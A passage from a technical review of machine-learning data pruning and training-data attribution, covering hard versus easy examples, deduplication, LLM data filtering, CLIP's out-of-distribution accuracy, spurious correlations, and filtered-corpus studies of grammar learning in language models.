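The student that Sorscher and colleagues analyse instead learns the boundary with the widest margin, like a support vector machine. Once it has enough data to point roughly the same way as the teacher, the easy examples lie far from its boundary, so deleting them changes little. The hard ones lie close to the boundary and determine its exact position. Keeping hard examples therefore becomes better than keeping easy ones as data become plentiful. Simulations matched this theory, which used a method from statistical physics, and Sorscher and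 colleagues saw the same switch when they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) has since proved that keeping easy examples is optimal when data are scarce relative to the number of dimensions, and that a slight variant of keeping hard ones is optimal when data are plentiful.

The theory also predicts how much pruning can help. With random data, the student's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, because each new example is more likely to be redundant. Selecting ever harder examples from an ever larger pool can make the error fall exponentially with the number kept. But this requires an accurate ranking, and in practice the margins come from a briefly trained probe model, not the teacher. If the angle between the probe and the teacher is 10°, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit.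 At 20°, the limit is 46%.

### Results on ImageNet

Sorscher and colleagues compared several scores of how hard each ImageNet image is by training a ResNet-50 on only the images each score rated hardest. The table gives the network's top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among its five best guesses. Training on all the images gave 90.85%. The prototype score, which needs no labels, groups images by their embeddings (lists of numbers that a network computes to represent them) and treats images far from their group's centre as hard.

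| Score | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 89.82 | 89.88 | 89.11 | 88.21 |
| Memorisation | 90.21 | 90.66 | 89.84 | 89.03 |
| Forgetting events | 90.35 | 90.12 | 89.49 | 89.11 |
| EL2N (20 networks) | 90.35 | 89.70 | 90.35 | 88.67 |
| Prototypes, no labels | 90.25 | 90.47 | 89.46 | 88.55 |

The gains are small compared with the noise. Two standard deviations across identical training runs is 0.54 points, which may explain why EL2N appears to do better with 70% of the images than with 80%. Memorisation beat random deletion at all four sizes, so chance is less likely to explain its gains. On CIFAR-10, half the images could be removed, but no score came close to that on ImageNet. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out many uninformative images, which may leave less to prune.

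Models trained on pruned data in this comparison ran for the same number of epochs, and so for fewer steps. When Sorscher and colleagues used the prototype score to delete 20% of the images and restored the original number of steps, accuracy rose from 90.20% to 90.50%. Shorter training therefore explains some of the apparent loss in accuracy from deleting data.

In their appendix on OOD accuracy, they test models on 17 datasets of distorted or restyled images. This table gives the average accuracy after deleting examples from either end of the prototype ranking.

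| Share deleted | Easy images deleted | Hard images deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.4 | 56.5 |
| 20% | 56.5 | 55.6 |
| 30% | 57.8 | 54.0 |
| 40% | 57.4 | 51.6 |
| 50% | 56.0 | 49.8 |

The model trained on all the images scored 58.2%. Another full-data model, trained with different software and image augmentation, scored 55.9%, so changing the training procedure affected the score about as much as deleting the easier half of ImageNet. Hard images clearly contributed more than easy ones. However, deleting the hard images also greatly reduced in-distribution accuracy, and the OOD losses may simply result from that. Without random deletions for comparison, the experiment can't show whether easy images contribute less than average.

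### A disagreement over memorised images

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, found that easy ImageNet images matter more. They ranked the images by self-influence, which applies the influence function to an example's effect on its own loss:

∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Self-influence is an alternative to the memorisation score that takes less compute. To make the calculation feasible for large networks, researchers kept only the directions in which the Hessian has the strongest curvature. They then ranked the images by self-influence, deleted equal shares from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and retrained a ResNet50. Deleting images with low self-influence harmed the network more than deleting those with high self-influence.

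Feldman and Zhang, however, had found that deleting highly memorised ImageNet images lowers accuracy more than deleting a random set. Both results can be true because one compares the most memorised examples with the least memorised, while the other compares the most memorised with a random set. Suppose deleting the most memorised third of a dataset lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, the middle third by 0.4 and the least memorised third by 4. If the effects roughly add up, deleting a random third lowers it by about their average, 2.6 points. Deleting the most memorised third would then reduce accuracy more than deleting a random third, but less than deleting the least memorised third.

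Other ImageNet results show that the choice of control can't fully explain the disagreement. If it could, deleting the least memorised images would do more damage than random deletion, but in Sorscher and colleagues' benchmark it did less. Their out-of-distribution experiment also compared opposite ends of a ranking, as Schioppa and colleagues did, and the hard images mattered more even for in-distribution accuracy.

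The scores may differ more than their definitions suggest. Sorscher and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.7 between memorisation and EL2N on ImageNet, whereas Paul and colleagues found no correlation between memorisation and their scores on CIFAR-100. Class balance is another possible cause. When Sorscher and colleagues deleted images by any of the scores they tested, some classes lost far more images than others, which lowered accuracy, so they kept at least half of each class's proportional share. Schioppa and colleagues mention no such safeguard, and deleting their lowest scorers could have left some easy classes with very few images. A decisive experiment would compare deleting the highest scorers, the lowest scorers and a random set, using one score throughout and the same number of images from each class.

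In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on three language tasks. They used influence functions to estimate how much each training example affected the probability of its own label, then compared deleting the highest-scoring examples with deleting random ones. On SST-2, a set of 6,920 sentences from film reviews, deleting the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%, averaged over five retraining runs. Deleting high-scoring examples also lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones when the task was to sort questions by topic or judge whether one sentence implies another, and on a subset of CIFAR-10.

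An influence-function score can therefore find examples that are more useful than random ones. Zheng and Jiang did not delete the low-scoring examples, so their results don't contradict those of Schioppa and colleagues. They showed that the high-scoring ones were atypical. In the top-scoring tenth of negative reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% for all negative reviews. Many in the top tenth praised a film before criticising it.

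In a noisy dataset, a high self-influence score often indicates an error rather than a rare but useful example. Schioppa and colleagues trained translation models on 100 million German-English sentence pairs from the web, many of which were not translations. Training on all the pairs gave a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) of 17.8. Training on only the 10% with the lowest self-influence raised it to 30.8. Training on the lowest 1% gave only 19.6, probably because those pairs were mostly very short phrases such as "Statistics Switzerland".

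### Losses in single classes

A pruning method can preserve average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) found an extreme case in Dynamic Uncertainty, which keeps the images whose predicted probabilities vary most during training. In tests with one network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, it had arguably the best average accuracy of the methods they compared, but very poor accuracy on the worst class. When it kept a tenth of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely.

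The DRoP method first trains a model on all the data and measures its error on each class. It then keeps a share of each class in proportion to that error, choosing the images within the class at random. Deleting half of CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than 6 points. Deleting images can therefore improve a model's accuracy on a class it did poorly on, even if the deleted images are ordinary and correctly labelled.

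A small example shows why. Two equally common classes form bell curves along a line, one centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold with the fewest errors misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Randomly deleting half of the narrow class moves the best threshold towards that class, and both error rates become 9.1%. Deleting the points nearest each class's centre also removes more of the narrow class than the wide one, but the threshold barely moves because the points around it remain.

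Vysogorets and colleagues also kept the class proportions that existing pruning scores produced but chose the images within each class at random. This often gave better worst-class accuracy than choosing the images by score. Some of the apparent effect of particular examples may therefore come from class proportions.

### Duplicates

Deduplication deletes surplus copies of an example and keeps one. The remaining copy may still be important even if deleting the others does no harm, as with the duplicated point in the least-squares example.

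Exact matching misses two photographs of the same scene or two articles that tell the same story in different words. SemDeDup, a method by Abbas and colleagues, looks for these semantic duplicates by comparing embeddings. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes its use on training videos. The developers grouped the embeddings into 10,000 clusters, compared pairs only within each cluster, and kept the highest-resolution version from each set of duplicates. This removed about 30% of the data.

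The threshold for calling two items duplicates involves a trade-off between removing redundancy and keeping useful documents. *CuraWeb* (2026) found clusters of web pages in which up to 99.96% of the documents were redundant. But it warns that a fixed cut-off, such as a cosine similarity of 0.95 between embeddings, can also delete useful documents that merely resemble others. It uses a weighted vote for borderline cases, which preserves more technical text.

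Duplicates can make a model worse as well as waste computation. *SEDD* (2025) cites earlier work in which deduplication improved language models' predictions on held-out text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studied how repeated text reduces what models learn from a given amount of computation, using models of up to 344 million parameters and one run per setting. It cautions against deleting text in minority domains or less common languages just because it looks repetitive.

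### How computation and model capacity change the best subset

Whether to keep easy or hard examples also depends on the amount of training. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (2026) finds that easy images are better when there is little computation or room for only a few images per class, and hard ones are better when there is more. Its pruning score, CAD-Prune, is calculated from a model trained with the same amount of computation as the final one. The score favours images whose predictions are still changing near the end of that run, because a model can only just learn them with that much computation.

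Language-model developers usually filter web text by estimated quality instead of difficulty. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens and found that filtered text gave better results on eight tasks than the same number of tokens sampled randomly from the same web data. Strict filtering has a bigger downside when a developer has enough compute to train on more text than passes the filter, because the developer must then either repeat good text or add worse text.

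*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared an unfiltered pool of web text with several filtered versions of it. The unfiltered pool produced the worst models when training used little computation, but it overtook every filtered version as computation grew. The better training set for a long run can therefore include documents that lower performance in a short one.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) similarly found that training on unique, unfiltered text beat repeating strictly filtered text, though it predicts that a moderate filter with some repetition would do better than either. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, overfit more to repeated data than ordinary models do, so strict filtering probably stops helping them sooner.

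*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reported the opposite result for German. Models that trained several times on small, high-quality subsets consistently beat models that trained once on larger, less filtered sets, and they were still improving after seven passes. Both findings may hold if seven passes are too few for repetition to do much harm, or if the gap in quality was wider in the German data. The German experiments covered a limited range of model sizes and token budgets, so the result could still reverse with more computation.

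## Removing images and measuring accuracy on shifted data

Deleting training images can lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy if the model learns to recognise a new style from them, or raise it if the model learns a spurious correlation from them.

### Close matches in CLIP's training set

CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions. Training on pairs from the web teaches it to compute similar embeddings for an image and its caption. It can then classify an image without further training by choosing which of several captions, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", fits best.

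CLIP is much more robust to changes of style than classifiers trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-Sketch is a test set of about 51,000 sketches of ImageNet's classes. An open version of CLIP, trained on the roughly 400 million web images in LAION-400M, classifies 49% of the sketches correctly. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet classifies only 28% correctly, even though it is more accurate than CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs (77% compared with 63%). One possible reason is that CLIP trained on near-duplicates of some of the test sketches. About 3.1% of the sketches have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

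Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this explanation by deleting training images and retraining. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine similarity of their embeddings from an existing CLIP model. A test image's nearest-neighbour similarity is its similarity to the closest training image. CLIP classified about 35% of sketches correctly when this similarity was around 0.38, and about 69% when it was close to 1. This correlation doesn't prove that the close matches helped, because sketches with many close matches on the web may also be easier to classify.

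The retraining experiments started from LAION-200M, a version of the dataset without its semantic duplicates. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ranked its images by similarity to the nearest test image and deleted 50, 100 or 150 million of them. Near-pruning deleted the most similar images first, far-pruning deleted the least similar first, and random pruning served as the control. Near-pruning lowered accuracy on the test set much faster than random pruning, while far-pruning had almost no effect until more than 100 million images were gone.

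The value of the deleted images depended on the test, so near-pruning had not simply removed the best images in the dataset. When the models had to recognise handwritten digits or house numbers, the pattern reversed in several cases, and near-pruning raised accuracy while far-pruning lowered it.

Far-pruning also produced a subset of 100 million images that preserves CLIP's performance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the images closest to any of six ImageNet test sets, and the resulting model averaged 50.7% across them. Training on all of LAION-200M gave the same average, and training on LAION-400M gave 51.1%. Training on a subset of the same size, chosen only by removing semantic duplicates, gave 43.7%. Because far-pruning used the test images to choose which training images to keep, it is not a general pruning method, and the other 100 million images may well matter for other tasks.

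Near-pruning can't show what close matches contribute, because the 50 million images it removes include many that only loosely resemble a test image. For the main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the image in ImageNet's training set most similar to each test image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar still. If the closest ImageNet image to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.60, a LAION image at 0.61 is deleted and one at 0.59 is kept. They also added ImageNet's training set to LAION-200M, so that the closest remaining match for each test image was the same in both datasets.

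The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained from scratch after these deletions. ImageNet-R is a test set of renditions, such as paintings and cartoons.

| Deleted close matches to | Images deleted | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
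| All six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

The other four test sets consist of photographs. For each, fewer than 400,000 LAION images exceeded the limit, and deleting those images made little difference.

Removing the close matches to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 percentage points. Judging by the usual relation between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on sketches, a classifier trained on ImageNet that got 68% of photographs right would get only about 14% of sketches right. CLIP's lead over such a classifier shrank from about 36 points to 31, so close matches account for roughly a seventh of the original lead. The table has no control in which the same number of images were removed at random, but the deletion removed only 4% of the training set, so the smaller dataset probably explains little of the drop.

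Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close matches don't explain most of CLIP's OOD accuracy. They also suggest that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better. The experiment supports this second claim less well, because the pruned dataset still contained many sketches. About 8.9 million of its images came within 10% of the similarity limit for ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. They acknowledge that they did not remove the whole style, which would have required a classifier that could reliably recognise sketches.

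### Removing a whole visual style

The same group later built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture, since drawings and paintings usually simplify the fine texture that photographs keep. They trained classifiers on these labels and accepted only confident decisions, which had a precision of 98% on held-out images. This yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION-200M.

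They also applied the classifiers to the earlier dataset that lacked the close matches to all six test sets. At least 6.4% of its images, or more than 11 million, were renditions.

To measure how much CLIP depends on renditions, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models on 57 million images each, varying the share of renditions. They then removed images in the wrong style from several test sets of photographs and renditions, and evaluated the models on the remaining images.

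| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |

The model trained only on natural images was less than half as accurate on renditions as the one trained on a random sample. That comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of renditions, because the natural set also lacks the ambiguous images. The two mixtures do isolate it, because they differ from the natural set only in that clear renditions replace some of the natural images. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, so the model trained on natural images was not worse in general.

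Training on more natural images did not close the gap. At every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on natural images had only about 0.4 times the accuracy of its random counterpart on most rendition tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, but they had no more natural images to test this.

Photographs still contribute something, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance and models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

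The later paper describes its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. The result does undermine the idea that CLIP generalises from photographs to sketches because its dataset is large and diverse. But it doesn't contradict the narrower finding that deleting the closest matches to the test images reduces accuracy only slightly, since other renditions can take their place. CLIP needs renditions in its training set to recognise renditions well, but they don't have to closely match the test images. It might combine what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog. Testing that would require deleting every sketch of a dog while keeping the other sketches, which neither experiment did.

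### Why models rely on spurious correlations

Renditions raise OOD accuracy by adding a style that the training set would otherwise lack. Other images lower it by linking a label to something irrelevant. A photograph of a cow on grass can be called a carrier because it pairs the spurious feature, grass, with its usual label, while a photograph of a cow on sand is a counterexample.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, explain why even a linear classifier often uses the background when shape alone identifies every cow. They study tasks in which the reliable features, such as shape, fully determine the label and, within each class, are independent of the background. They identify two causes, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

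The geometric skew affects a classifier with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. If the classifier gives the background a weight of w, this adds w to the margin of every carrier and subtracts w from the margin of every counterexample. The shape features must then supply a margin of only 1 − w for carriers, but 1 + w for counterexamples. Using the background makes the weights smaller overall when counterexamples are rare, because fitting a few examples takes smaller weights than fitting many. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the necessary weights grow with the number of examples.

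Let r be the size of the smallest shape weights that fit the counterexamples alone, divided by the size of those that fit the whole training set. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Switching the background of a carrier with a margin of exactly 1 would then lower its margin by at least 1.2, so the classifier would get it wrong. If r is 0.9, w is at most 0.11, and the same switch would lower the margin by at most 0.22. Adding varied counterexamples raises r, which reduces the classifier's reliance on the background.

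The statistical skew comes from gradient descent. At the start of training, every example has about the same loss, so the first steps change the background weight in proportion to the share of carriers minus the share of counterexamples. With ten carriers for every counterexample, this difference is 0.82. Later steps can correct the weight, but the gradients shrink as the fit improves. Without geometric skew, the background's contribution relative to shape's falls only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of training time. Halving its value at 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

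Repeating images is enough to cause a statistical skew. Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced dataset in which each image appeared twice, once with the spurious feature matching its label and once with the feature contradicting it. They then duplicated the matching versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Neural networks trained on the resulting dataset relied more on the spurious feature, so duplicates can affect OOD accuracy even when they add no information.

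### How few carriers are enough

Very few carriers can create a spurious correlation when there are no counterexamples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion, a dataset of clothing images, each with at least 50,000 training images. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points.

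One to three carriers were enough to increase this count significantly when the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image. Smaller, more concentrated patterns generally had weaker effects. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 carriers, but accuracy on the original test images hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all models, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

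The effect also occurs with natural features, though less reliably. Yang and colleagues used a dataset of objects photographed in contexts such as autumn, water and rock. In each trial, they removed all training images with one context, then put back a few from a single class. In five of nine trials, putting back ten images made the network assign other objects in that context to the chosen class significantly more often.

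If the carriers are known, one can delete them and retrain the network. Yang and colleagues also tried to remove their effect from a trained network in two ways that needed less computation, but neither was effective. One of them used influence functions for groups of examples.

### Why hard carriers matter most

Least-squares regression suggests that carriers of a spurious feature have the largest effect when the other features predict their targets poorly. If only one training example contains sand, the coefficient for sand equals the error that a model trained on the other examples makes on that one. If that example's target is 1, sand gets a coefficient of 0.05 when the other features predict 0.95, and 0.8 when they predict 0.2.

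Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and scored each image by the network's error on it early in training. They then drew a line through the centre of either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest images in one class and trained a new network. At test time, they drew the line on every image of a second class.

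The network assigned nearly all the test images to the first class when the hardest 100 images contained the line, but made almost none of these mistakes when the easiest 100 contained it, even with a wider line. Each set made up only 0.2% of the training data. When the line was in the easy images, the network relied on it in the early epochs but stopped as training continued, whereas its reliance persisted or grew when the line was in the hard images.

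A language experiment gave a similar result. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Mulchandani and Kim removed all training examples with negation words, then added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. They measured accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, known as worst-group accuracy. Here, that subgroup was examples from the other two classes with "never" added. Worst-group accuracy was 67.42% when "never" was added to no training examples, 55.22% when it was added to the 100 easiest contradictions and 1.04% when it was added to the 100 hardest.

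These experiments add the spurious feature to chosen examples. To test removal, Mulchandani and Kim trained a classifier to distinguish men from women, using celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset in which only men wore glasses. Deleting the hardest 10% of the images of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, without a significant loss of overall accuracy. Deleting up to 97% of those images, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement, because the hard images that remained were enough to maintain the correlation.

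#### The pruning rule

Mulchandani and Kim turn this into a pruning rule with two versions, and the right one depends on how strongly the model relies on the spurious feature compared with the reliable ones.

A relatively weak spurious feature hardly affects how difficult an image is to learn, so the images that contain it are spread evenly across the difficulty ranking. Deleting the hardest images in each class therefore removes the hardest ones with the feature, and there is no need to identify which images contain it. This worked on CelebA and on a set of ImageNet classes where the model had mistaken dog sleds for skis because both appear in snow.

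If the spurious feature is strong, the network can classify the examples that contain it by that feature alone. Those examples become easy, and the hardest ones are mostly those without the feature. In the standard version of MultiNLI, for example, almost half of the examples with the spurious feature were in the easiest quarter of the data and only 15% were in the hardest quarter. For these cases, Mulchandani and Kim use labels that identify the examples with the feature and delete only the hardest of them.

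With group labels, the rule raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. On Waterbirds, where most landbirds appear over land and most waterbirds over water, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. The Waterbirds result also involved deleting images until both classes were the same size, so some of the gain may come from class balance instead of the choice of hard carriers.

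### Finding harmful examples with datamodels

Difficulty is only an indirect sign that a training example does harm. In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues instead estimate how each example affects performance on the groups where the model does badly. Their method, D3M (Data Debiasing with Datamodels), uses linear datamodels estimated with TRAK.

D3M needs group labels for a small validation set but not for the training set. For each training example i and each group g, it averages the example's estimated effects on the validation examples in that group, giving τ(g)ᵢ. A positive value means that the example helps the group. It then combines the groups into one score,

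Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g),

where both sums run over the groups and ℓ_g is the model's average loss on group g. Groups with a higher loss get more weight. With losses of 1.0 and 0.2, for instance, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. A training example with an effect of −0.02 on the first group and +0.03 on the second has a score of −0.0045, so it does harm overall even though its unweighted effects add up to a positive number. D3M deletes every example with a negative score and retrains.

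Jain and colleagues tested this on a CelebA task in which a model classifies faces as young or old. Old men and young women made up about 40,000 of the training images, and old women and young men about 10,000. Balancing the groups would mean deleting 30,000 images. D3M deleted only about 10,000 and raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%. It also did better than deleting images at random, either from the whole training set or from the larger groups, so neither the smaller dataset nor the change in group sizes explains the whole gain.

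The table compares worst-group accuracy after training on all the data, on a random subset with equal groups, and on the examples that D3M kept.

| Task | Spurious feature | All data | Equal groups | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | Gender | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

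Equalising the groups achieves most of the gain on blond hair and Waterbirds, so choosing particular examples adds little on those tasks, but it adds much more on the other two.

Some of the harmful examples in the age task were mislabelled. Scores were especially low for people labelled young with grey hair and for people labelled old with bushy eyebrows or stubble. Jain and colleagues found label errors in a large fraction of the images they inspected from the lowest-scoring groups. Some people labelled as grey-haired were platinum blond. Deleting the five lowest-scoring groups of this kind raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, more than half of the full gain. D3M therefore doesn't separate spurious correlations from other harmful features of the data.

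D3M can also work without group labels, by looking for validation examples that depend on a different part of the training set from the rest. This version reached 76.0% on the age task. On ImageNet, it picked out differences such as whether a person was holding the tench (a fish) or whether a cauliflower was cooked. For red wolves, whose coats do not always look red, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.6% to 39.3% with automatic groups and to 52.4% with groups assigned by hand. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. But each class had only 50 test images, so these estimates are rough.

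### When the two rules conflict

Deleting the hardest images and deleting those with negative D3M scores can have opposite effects when the spurious correlation is strong. Suppose 950 of 1,000 cow photographs show grass and 50 show sand. A network that relies on the background learns the 950 quickly and the 50 slowly. Deleting the hardest 5% of the class could then remove every cow on sand, leaving only cows on grass. D3M would probably keep most of the sand photographs, because training on them improves accuracy for cows on sand.

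The rules are more likely to agree when the spurious feature is weak. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cows wear a yellow ear tag that no other animal in the training set has, and the tag hardly affects difficulty. The hardest photographs will then include some of the tagged cows. D3M should also give the photographs of those cows low scores, provided the validation set includes other animals with tags. Both rules also tend to remove mislabelled images.

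Mulchandani and Kim use group labels to keep the counterexamples, which prevents the worst conflict between the two rules. The rules could still disagree about a hard carrier that helps the model learn something useful about shape. Neither paper reports how much the two selections overlap, and the published gains are not directly comparable. On Waterbirds, for example, training on all the data gave 74.8% in one paper and 57.9% in the other, which used a smaller network. The largest networks in these pruning experiments were the size of ResNet-50 and BERT, an early language model, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

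The effect of pruning also depends on the kind of shift. Removing hard images to get rid of a spurious correlation could make a model worse at handling a change of style, as happened when Sorscher and colleagues deleted hard ImageNet images.

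## Removing sentences from a language model's training text

In filtered-corpus training, linguists delete every sentence that contains a certain grammatical construction, train a language model from scratch on the rest, and test it on that construction. The equivalent for images would be to delete every sketch of one kind of object, which neither CLIP experiment did.

The test usually consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. BLiMP, a standard collection of these, includes "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. A model that matches the verb to the subject, "sketch", gets this pair right, while one that matches it to the nearest noun, "lights", gets it wrong. The two rules agree on most sentences.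 They can disagree when a phrase such as "of lights" separates the subject from its verb, and the filter for this pair deletes every such sentence from the training text.

Sentences that contain the construction are direct evidence for it, and sentences that don't contain it but help a model learn it are indirect evidence. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, take this distinction from research on how children acquire language. In the example, filtering would leave sentences like "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", which could still teach the model that verbs agree with their subjects, because "suffer" agrees with "boys" and not with "Natalie".

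If a model trained on the filtered text still passes the test, it may have learned the rule from indirect evidence. The filter may also have missed some direct evidence, or the model's inductive bias may favour the right rule with little help from the data. To show that particular sentences provided the indirect evidence, an experimenter has to delete those as well.

### A rare construction and its commoner relatives

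Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, used this design for fifteen grammatical phenomena. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, rebuilt the filters and found that direct evidence accounted for between less than 0.01% and 18.3% of the Wikipedia text, depending on the phenomenon. They describe the effects of deleting all of it as generally modest. Patil and colleagues had shown that models could often learn a phenomenon without direct evidence of it, but not which other sentences the models had learned it from.

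In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) looked for the training sentences that help a model learn phrases like "a beautiful five days", which unusually combine "a" with a plural noun. They trained models with 97 million parameters on about 100 million words, roughly what a person might encounter while growing up. Only 2,448 of the 11.5 million sentences, or 0.02%, contained the construction.

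A model passed a test item only if it scored the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". Models trained on all the text passed 70% of the items, and models trained without the construction passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. Ranking the five phrases at random would give 20%, and 47% is far above both figures. Models that only track sequences of two or four words passed none of the items.

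They also trained models on text in which an impossible order, such as "five beautiful a days", replaced the real construction. These models passed about 43% of tests on the real construction, which they had never seen, but only 37% of tests on the invented order in their training text. The rest of the text evidently supports the real construction much better than the invented one.

Misra and Mahowald looked for that support by deleting more common constructions along with the rare one. They then measured the probability the model assigned to the correct test phrases, adjusting for length and word frequency. Deleting 15,781 phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference. But deleting 62,744 sentences that treat a plural quantity as a single unit, such as "a few plums" or "6 months is a long time", made the test phrases substantially less probable. Randomly removing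 about nine times as many unrelated sentences reduced their probability less. Misra and Mahowald added other sentences to keep every training set the same length, so the loss of text can't explain the result.

The same deletions had much less effect when the 2,448 direct examples stayed in the training set, so direct and indirect evidence can partly replace each other. Models trained with the half of the direct examples that had more varied wording generally learned the construction better than models trained with the other half, which often repeated phrases like "a great many things".

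### Searching the whole corpus for indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help. Dai and colleagues instead ranked every training sentence by its estimated influence and then tested the ranking by retraining. They studied the same fifteen phenomena as Patil and colleagues, using 2.44 million sentences from Wikipedia. They trained five reference models, each with about 67 million parameters, that differed only in their initial weights.

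Ranking the sentences requires a measurement with a useful gradient. Accuracy doesn't have one, because it changes only when a model switches its preference in some pair. Dai and colleagues therefore used the margin m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and gave each pair the loss

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The gradient of this loss weights each pair by σ(−m). The weight is 0.95 if the model prefers the wrong sentence by 3 nats, 0.5 if it has no preference, and 0.05 if it prefers the right one by 3 nats. The ranking therefore favours training sentences that would improve weak or wrong preferences. The influence estimates came from EK-FAC, with an adjustment to stop sentences with large gradients from dominating.

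For each phenomenon and each reference model, the researchers set aside the direct evidence and deleted the 60,000 most influential of the other sentences, about 2.5% of the training set. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, with the remaining sentences in the same order, and tested it on minimal pairs that they had not used in the ranking. Training all the models took about 5,700 GPU hours.

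They compared this with three other deletions of 60,000 sentences:

- The matched random control replaced each indirect sentence on the deletion list with a random one of the same length and similar average word frequency.
- The lexical control consisted of the sentences whose vocabulary was most similar to that of the minimal pairs used for the ranking.
- The direct-evidence group was a random sample of the sentences that the filter had caught. Only five phenomena had enough of them.

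The table shows the average accuracy for eight of the fifteen phenomena, with the ungrammatical choice in brackets.

| Example | All data | Random deleted | Lexical deleted | Direct deleted | Indirect deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's herself who Karen criticized (criticized Karen) | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | – | 6.3% |
| Only (Even) Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | – | 42.0% |
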